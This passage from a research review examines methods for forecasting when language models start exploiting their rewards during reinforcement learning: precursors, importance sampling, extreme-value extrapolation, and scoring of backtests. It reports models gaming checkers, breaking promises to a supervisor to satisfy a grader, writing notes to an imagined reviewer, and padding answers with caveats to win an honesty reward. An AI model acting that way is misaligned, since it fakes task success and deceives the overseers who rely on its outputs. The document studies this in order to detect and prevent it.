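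They applied this method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations.

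This measure needs no list of loopholes, which makes it attractive for a run whose exploits nobody has anticipated. In a separate experiment, training GPT-OSS-120B to exploit its reward raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points, so the measure and exploitation are related. But the second measurement came after the model had learned to exploit, so it doesn't show whether the increase would come before exploitation in an ordinary run or result from it. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether the measure predicts onset.

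### Estimating an exploit rate too low to observe

A developer can also try to measure the exploit itself while it is still too rare to appear in ordinary samples. The usual method is importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change.

Suppose a model starts its reasoning with a remark about a loophole in one attempt out of 10,000, and then exploits the loophole half the time. These exploits occur in 0.005% of attempts, so a developer would need about two million rollouts to see 100 of them. Instead, the developer can write the remark at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. In 200 such rollouts, about 100 will be exploits. Each counts as only 1/10,000 of an exploit, because the model would rarely have made the remark by itself. The estimate is

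(100 × 1/10,000) / 200 = 0.005%

In general, the developer draws an opening y from some other source, which produces it with probability q(y). A rollout that exploits the reward counts as p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model would have written y itself, and any other rollout counts as zero. The average over all rollouts is the estimated exploit rate.

Now suppose the model also exploits the loophole by accident in 0.1% of the attempts that start with ordinary reasoning. The true rate is about 0.105%, but the developer's estimate is still 0.005%, too low by a factor of 21, because every sampled attempt began with the remark. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. If the other source occasionally produces ordinary openings, the method is correct on average, but most estimates will be too low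 and a few will be far too high.

EleutherAI tested importance sampling on copies of GPT-OSS-20B saved during supervised training on exploits, using kinds of exploit that were not in the training examples. To get openings, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of the model on solutions that exploited the tested loopholes, without any reasoning. They then had this "donor" write reasoning and used the first few words of that reasoning as openings for the model under study.

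The donor's openings resembled the model's own reasoning much more closely than openings from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an unrelated model. For five-word openings, the model under study typically assigned the donor's words a probability about 400,000 times higher. The donor's openings also led to exploits more often, in 4.1% of cases compared with 0.5%.

Even so, the early estimates were far too low:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
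|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by roughly two to five orders of magnitude. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the true rate rose. The last two estimates are not valid probabilities, which can happen when a few rollouts are weighted much more heavily than the rest. The estimates became reasonably accurate only once exploits were common enough to find by ordinary sampling, so a developer could not have used a low early estimate as evidence that a run was safe.

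The trend in the estimates was more useful. For each kind of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. The rate did so in six of 16 cases. With three checkpoints, all six had steeper slopes than any of the other ten. With openings from Claude, the slopes separated the two groups no better than chance.

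EleutherAI warns that this task was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from a model that had never trained on exploits, so a method could do well just by telling the two models apart. The exploit-trained model supplied only two negative cases, along with all six positive ones. A random ordering of those eight cases would perfectly separate the positives from the negatives one time in 28. The result is a good reason to try the method in reinforcement learning, where a developer would need to distinguish between similarly trained runs that turn out differently.

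### Exploits that begin as accidents

To find out why the early estimates were so low, EleutherAI also searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". Such words were absent from three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, 62.5% of the 56 at checkpoint 15, and 16.7% of the 192 at checkpoint 44. Most early exploits seem to have been accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to produce a program that fooled the checker. The donor's openings were mostly about exploiting the checker, so they missed the most common way these early exploits arose.

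The model studied by Beigi and colleagues changed in a similar way. In an example from step 40, it returned an object that compares equal to everything and seemed to treat this as a correct solution. By step 140, it wrote that the same trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests.

Any precursor based on deliberate reasoning can miss accidental exploits. Reinforcement learning rewards an accidental exploit as much as a deliberate one, so exploits could become common before the model describes them as exploits. A developer who searched the reasoning for signs of intent would then get no warning. Checking the model's programs would find both kinds, but only after the model had produced some exploits.

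Estimates might improve if the openings covered more of the routes to an exploit. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) shifted a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then blended the altered model with the original to keep the two from differing too much. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In the earlier example of an exploit that starts at one in a million, finding ten exploits in the copy saved at step 20 would take 1.35 million rollouts. A similar reduction would bring that to between about 68,000 and 135,000. But the method needs examples of the unwanted behaviour to find the right shift and to tune it.

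Yang and colleagues removed that requirement by adjusting the model's weights to make the rare event more likely, while limiting how far the model moved from the original. They tested events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with the compute for training included. The tests used models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and events simple enough to have reliable reference probabilities. A developer would also need a signal that guides the search toward the exploit, which is harder to write for a test-rigging program than for the presence of a particular word.

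### Extrapolating from the most exploitable tasks

The full run may also contain tasks that are much easier to exploit than any in the pilot. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem for finished models. They used a small test set to predict the worst response a model would give across a very large number of user queries. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would show a particular unwanted behaviour, then extrapolated from the queries with the highest probabilities.

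They convert each probability p to a score:

−ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory predicts that, for many distributions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extrapolate.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pilot tasks. The tenth most exploitable has an exploit probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most exploitable has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Moving from the top 1 in 100 tasks to the top 1 in 1,000 shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third. The most exploitable of 10,000 tasks should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the most exploitable of 100,000 about 1.7%. The developer could expect the full run to include tasks on which the model finds the exploit within a few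 dozen attempts, even if the pilot had no exploits.

The result is sensitive to a few extreme tasks. If the highest pilot probability were 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 tasks would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%. Jones and colleagues tested the method by using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000. Most of these forecasts were about whether models would reveal dangerous chemical or biological information. The predicted maximum was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have missed by several orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

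A developer would first have to measure exploit probabilities as low as one in a million. Jones and colleagues usually avoided this by calculating the probability of one specific sentence without generating any samples. An exploit can take the form of many different programs, so the probability of any one of them could greatly understate the risk. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues measured probabilities by repeated sampling, and the highest probabilities often followed the expected line.

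The forecast also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, and some rewordings raised the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about one in a million to 19%. A pilot whose tasks differ only in style from those of the full run could therefore give a misleading forecast.

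Jones and colleagues also keep the model fixed while the number of queries grows, whereas during reinforcement learning every exploit the model finds can make the next one more likely. Their method could estimate how exploitable a large set of tasks is for one saved copy of the model, and a developer could repeat it for later copies to see whether the risk is growing. It doesn't predict when exploitation will begin, because exploitation can take over at very different times in runs that start from the same model, as Deng and colleagues found.

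## Whether forecasts hold for larger runs and unlisted exploits

Researchers have tested onset forecasts on fairly small models, over a few hundred training steps, with exploits they already knew about. The developers who most need a forecast train larger models for thousands of steps, on tasks whose loopholes nobody has fully listed. Supporters of forecasting expect the methods to carry over, citing the success of long-range capability forecasts.

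### How far capability forecasts reach

The strongest such evidence is in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, for which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train models on mathematics. Every 100 steps they sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems held out from training. They then fitted the share of correct answers, R, to an S-shaped curve:

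R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the pass rate before training and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and does not yet follow the curve.

The forecast depended heavily on the choice of curve. Researchers usually fit a power law to forecast how well a model will learn to predict text. When fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, a power law predicted a ceiling of 100%, while the S-shaped curve predicted 64.5%. The run leveled off near 65%. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered the power law's prediction to 74% but did not change the S-shaped curve's.

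The table shows how far the researchers extrapolated. Its last two columns, calculated from their fitted constants, give the share of its eventual gain that each model had made by the end of the fitted data and by the end of the run.

| Model | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Checked up to (GPU-hours) | Gain made by the cut | Gain made by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, large batches | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
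| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |
| 8 billion parameters, standard batches | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |

The later measurements closely followed the predicted curves. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within 0.015 of one another, and the researchers used 0.02 as their margin of error.

But the data used for each fit already covered about nine-tenths of the gain. In the longest run, the fitted curve rises by no more than about 0.03 after the cutoff, so a developer who assumed no further improvement would have been almost as accurate. The result is good evidence that a stable recipe stays on its plateau for a long time, but weaker evidence that early data can predict a large change. A developer who stopped that run at 10,000 hours would have had only 46% of the gain to fit.

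Many runs end while the score is still rising steeply. Most runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) were too short to level off, and their scores followed a straight line, rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. A straight line has no ceiling, so it can't show where improvement will stop. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also fitted curves to the earlier part of training and checked them against later results. The accuracy of the predictions depended on the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

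Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, extrapolated much further. They trained agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute. Their predictions of the average game score were unreliable, but their predictions of an Elo rating, which depends on how often one agent outscores another on the same levels, were accurate. Their scaling law relates separate runs, each with the best model size for its compute budget, so it doesn't describe how a single run changes as it continues. In Craftax, the best model size rose overall as compute grew, but it shrank over part of the range. They argue from this that developers should not expect a scaling law in every environment.

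### Why exploitation may not follow the same curve

Khatri and colleagues could extrapolate performance only for recipes that remained stable. A recipe based on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and their own starting recipe did so after about 3,500. The best warning was a separate measurement, the share of answers cut off by the length limit. When it reached 10% to 15%, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. This supports looking for precursors, at least for this kind of failure.

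The fitted score also comes from an automatic checker, so the curve may fit just as well if the model learns to exploit the checker. Even without a known exploit, the held-out score did not always track broader ability. In small-batch runs, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the held-out score kept rising.

A rare exploit would also have no detectable effect on the part of the run used for fitting. The 100,000-hour run had 7,400 steps. Suppose that at step 3,700 the model exploits the checker in one answer out of 10,000, and that the log-odds of an exploit rise by 0.005 per step. The 16,000 answers in that step's evaluation would contain one or two exploits, which could change the pass rate by only about 0.01 percentage points. By about step 5,540, half of all answers would be exploits. A developer who fitted the first half of the run would get the same curve whether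 or not exploits were going to become common later.

A theory of long training by Cheng and colleagues suggests another difference. They treat each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution, and work out which strategies remain after unlimited training with a vanishingly small KL penalty. In that limit, the model approaches a new task using only the strategies that worked on the most training tasks, with tasks similar to the new one given more weight.

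They apply this to honest reasoning, but the same mathematics covers any strategy that earns reward. Suppose a new task is equally similar to three training tasks. One honest method works on two of them, another works on one, and an exploit works on all three. The model would eventually use only the exploit on the new task. On the training tasks, the strategies that earn reward keep their original proportions, so an exploit that began a thousand times rarer than an honest method would remain so. A low hack rate in training could therefore understate the rate on new tasks. The theory assumes that training tasks are unrelated to one another and doesn't predict when any of this would happen, but it is a reason to test a pilot's saved models on tasks outside its training set.

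### The range of the onset forecasts

No published onset forecast has been tested over anything like the length of the capability runs.

| Method | Models | Exploits | Extent of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted gold-reward curve (Gao and colleagues) | Mostly 1.2 billion parameters, with one comparison at 6 billion | Errors in a learned reward model | About 10 nats for best-of-n |
| Simulation (Deng and colleagues) | 0.6 billion parameters, used to forecast 4 billion | Two known loopholes | Runs of up to 400 steps |
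| Combined score for understanding exploits (Beigi and colleagues) | 14 billion parameters for the warning time | Three known loopholes | Onset near step 164 |
| Trend in estimated exploit rates (EleutherAI) | 20 billion parameters | Kinds left out of training | Supervised training only |

DeepSeek's run of 10,400 steps was 26 times as long as the longest run in the simulation study. The gap in compute is even larger. One run of Deng and colleagues' larger model took about 49 GPU-hours, while the longest run by Khatri and colleagues took roughly 2,000 times as many, on newer chips.

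The methods might still work at that scale. Gao and colleagues found that two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL distance, which is mildly encouraging. But Pan and colleagues found exploits that appeared only above a certain network size, so a developer can't assume that a larger model will follow the same course at a different speed.

### What can change late in a run

A forecast from a short pilot also assumes that the model will keep responding to its reward in much the same way. In their o3 experiments, Højmark and colleagues measured how much beliefs about the grader affect a model's behavior. Their results suggest that a model's response to its reward can change a great deal during one run.

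The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints on invented documents about three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law, and set those three against one another. The tendency to side with the grader rose during training, but the results changed comparatively little when the grader was not involved, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The researchers also considered longer reasoning and several other explanations, but none accounted for the rise.

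The effect of beliefs about the grader grew most clearly on short programming tasks and on the task that required breaking a promise. On a test that tempted the model to falsify reports, the effect was also small early in training and large late. On two other coding evaluations the effect grew less, and for some pairs of preferences the change was uncertain or slightly negative.

A developer who monitored only the model's written reasoning could have missed the change. On evaluations designed to reveal this tendency, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. The checkpoints differed in how much the model's beliefs about the grader affected its actions.

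A developer who stops a pilot near the early checkpoint could find little sensitivity to the grader and wrongly expect the same later. Repeating the short pilot would not help, because it would again stop before the sensitivity rises. The developer could instead measure sensitivity at several points in a longer run and look for a trend, though training dozens of copies for each measurement would be expensive.

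This is one run, and the researchers did not measure when exploitation began. Evidence also sometimes appears early. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that outputs from early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 included speculation about what a grader would check.

### Exploits nobody has listed

Forecasting when exploitation will begin requires someone to decide what counts as an exploit, either to label rollouts for a simulator or to choose examples for measuring precursors.

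A developer who has a gold reward can detect some exploits that nobody has listed. A strict test suite, for example, can reject a wrong program without identifying the trick that got it past a weaker suite. Beigi and colleagues' hack rate could therefore include a trick they had never seen, but their combined score would still be based on the tricks they already knew.

A forecast for listed exploits estimates when the first of them will take over. An unlisted exploit could take over sooner, so the forecast doesn't set a lower limit on when exploitation of any kind will begin. Suppose a forecast gives a 90% chance that no listed exploit will take over by step 200. If there is an independent 5% chance that an unlisted exploit will take over by then, the chance that no exploit will is about 86%. If the chance for unlisted exploits is 30%, the result is 63%. The developer can't tell from data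 on the listed exploits whether 5% or 30% is closer to the truth.

The timing of one exploit also poorly predicts the timing of another. Wang and colleagues planted several biases, and models usually learned to exploit those in tone and word choice early and the one toward self-praise later. The researchers link these differences to how closely each bias was connected to the task.

Using the forecast can make the problem worse. A developer who learns that a listed exploit will soon become common will probably close the loophole, and the forecast then no longer applies. Sixty steps after Beigi and colleagues closed all but one of their loopholes, the model was exploiting the remaining one in 49% to 61% of its answers, depending on which one was still open. In a real run, the remaining loophole might be one the developer doesn't know about.

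Some measurements may carry over to new exploits. Beigi and colleagues tested whether their activation directions could separate answers that showed an understanding of exploits from those that did not. Given a random pair with one answer of each kind, the directions ranked the two correctly 85% to 90% of the time, and 81% to 86% when the exploits came from a family the researchers had left out when calculating the directions. But all the families were ways to fool the same kind of programming test, and the researchers acknowledge that known exploits may not represent the variety in real training.

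A developer can also estimate how incomplete a list of exploits is by reading a random sample of accepted answers. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, divides the number of kinds of exploit seen exactly once by the total number of exploits found. If reviewers find 200 exploits and four kinds appear only once, about 2% of further exploits from the same model should be of kinds not yet seen. The estimate applies only to the sampled model, because later training could make one of the missing kinds the most common.

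### A rollback at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a real run with exploits that a list of coding tricks would not normally include. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept adding disclaimers and caveats to gain a reward meant to encourage honesty.

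The notes had spread from training tasks whose instructions did mention a reviewer. A pilot without those tasks might therefore never have produced the habit, and one with them would have had to run long enough for it to spread. The caveats exploited a reward that was meant to improve the model's behavior. A developer who adds such a reward also adds a new proxy that older runs can't have tested.

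Anthropic had already seen the general problem in Claude Sonnet 3.7, which tended to exploit its rewards. The company did not detect this until late in training, and it built better monitoring as a result. Anthropic does not report whether the notes to a reviewer or the excessive caveats had appeared in any earlier run or pilot. The case therefore can't show whether a forecast was possible, but it does show that monitoring and saved checkpoints can limit the damage when there is no forecast. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behavior and changed the training tasks.

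Anthropic's later review suggests that a complete list of exploits would be hard to make. In April, the company stopped changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments. The faults included broken tasks and configuration errors as well as exploitable rewards, so the figure is not a count of loopholes. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic says some flawed environments still escape detection.

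Exploits found this way can at least improve the next forecast. Anthropic collected 80 environments that models had exploited in real runs or that reviewers had found to be exploitable, then trained a model on them to study its behavior. A developer could use similar collections for reference runs. This would add to the list of exploits, though a new model could still find one that isn't on it.

### A fair test with completed runs

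Researchers could compare the forecasting methods without starting new expensive runs. They would take finished runs, hide the data after a cutoff, and use each method to forecast the rest. Cutoffs at 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the planned length would show how early each method becomes useful.

Several details would affect whether the test was fair:

- The cuts must depend on the planned length. If researchers cut each run halfway to its onset, the position of the cut would give away the answer.
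- Forecasters may use only what existed at the cut. An activation direction calculated at step 200 can't help to make a forecast at step 100.
- Runs that never reached onset must stay in the test. Without them, a method that always predicted exploitation would look better than it is.
- The researchers must fix the rule for onset beforehand. Wang and colleagues take the date that their pairs of thresholds give most often, and five of them checked their dates without seeing the labels.
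- Some recipes must be entirely new to the forecaster, because repeated runs of one recipe are similar.

The 325 runs that Deng and colleagues plan to release would be a good start. The records include the rollouts, rewards and exploit labels from every step, which is enough to test curve fitting, growth laws and simulation. Testing precursors would also require saved copies of the models.

Each method should beat three simple forecasts. The first always predicts that exploitation will not start before the run ends. The second assumes that exploitation has the same chance of starting at every step if it hasn't started already, and estimates that chance from other runs. The third uses the spread of onset times in repeated runs of the same recipe and ignores all data from the run being forecast. The third is usually the hardest to beat, and if a method can't beat it, the pilot run has added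 nothing useful to the forecast.

### Scoring the forecasts

A forecast that is too late is usually worse than one that is too early, because the developer keeps training a model that exploits its reward. Deng and colleagues' score for early onsets, the pinball loss, therefore penalizes late forecasts more heavily. For a single run, the penalty is 0.8 points for each step the forecast is late and 0.2 for each step it is early.

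Under this rule, the best forecast is the step that has a 20% chance of coming after onset. Moving the forecast one step later adds 0.8 points to the penalty if onset has already happened and subtracts 0.2 if it has not. These effects balance on average when the chance that onset has happened is 20%. A developer who thinks late forecasts are nine times as bad as early ones, rather than four times, should use the step with a 10% chance.

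Suppose four runs of one recipe were each planned to last 400 steps, and none had reached onset by the 25% cut at step 100. Three runs later reached onset, at steps 160, 220 and 300, and the fourth ended without reaching it. Each cell in the table gives the forecast and then the penalty.

| Forecast | Onset at 160 | Onset at 220 | Onset at 300 | No onset by 400 | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
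| Method being tested | 150: 2 | 240: 16 | 230: 14 | 330: 14 | 11.5 |
| Repeated runs | 170: 8 | 170: 10 | 170: 26 | 170: 46 | 22.5 |
| Constant hazard | 212: 41.6 | 212: 1.6 | 212: 17.6 | 212: 37.6 | 24.6 |
| No onset | 400: 192 | 400: 144 | 400: 80 | 400: 0 | 104 |

The constant-hazard forecast assumes a hazard of 0.002 per step, so the chance of onset reaches 20% about 112 steps after the cut, at step 212. The tested method's forecast was 20 steps too late for the second run and 70 steps too early for the third, but the late forecast was the more serious error.

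Predicting the same step for all four runs would have given an average error of at least 22, even if that step were chosen with hindsight. The method's average error was 11.5, which suggests that it found something in the first 100 steps that distinguished the runs from one another. With only four runs this could be luck, so a real test would need many recipes.

The table counts the run without onset as 400. This is harmless here as long as forecasts also stop at 400, because the 20% point stays the same unless it lies beyond the end of the run. But it gives "onset at step 400" and "no onset" the same score. Researchers should also ask for the probability that onset will occur before the run ends, and score it by its squared error. A forecast of 70% would score 0.09 if onset occurred and 0.49 if it did not.

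Deng and colleagues divide their penalties by the real onset, which works for comparing groups of runs. For single runs, this would give extra weight to early onsets and encourage forecasters to name a step earlier than their true 20% point, so the penalties here are in steps. Dividing them by the planned length does not cause this problem.

The share of clean runs also affects how forecasts score. If fewer than one run in five reaches onset, predicting "no onset" every time is the best fixed forecast under this penalty. That forecast would score much worse on a collection of runs designed to produce exploitation than it would in ordinary training.

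The same test can address both scale and unlisted exploits. To test scale, researchers could give forecasters pilots from models two, ten and fifty times smaller than the target, and measure how quickly the advantage over the simple forecasts disappears as the size gap grows. To test unlisted exploits, they could withhold every example of one exploit and score the forecasts on the onset of any exploitation, including through the hidden one. Deng and colleagues could run a version of this second test on their existing runs, which cover two loopholes. They refitted their simulator when they moved from one loophole to the other, so they have not yet tried to forecast an exploit that was missing from the reference runs.
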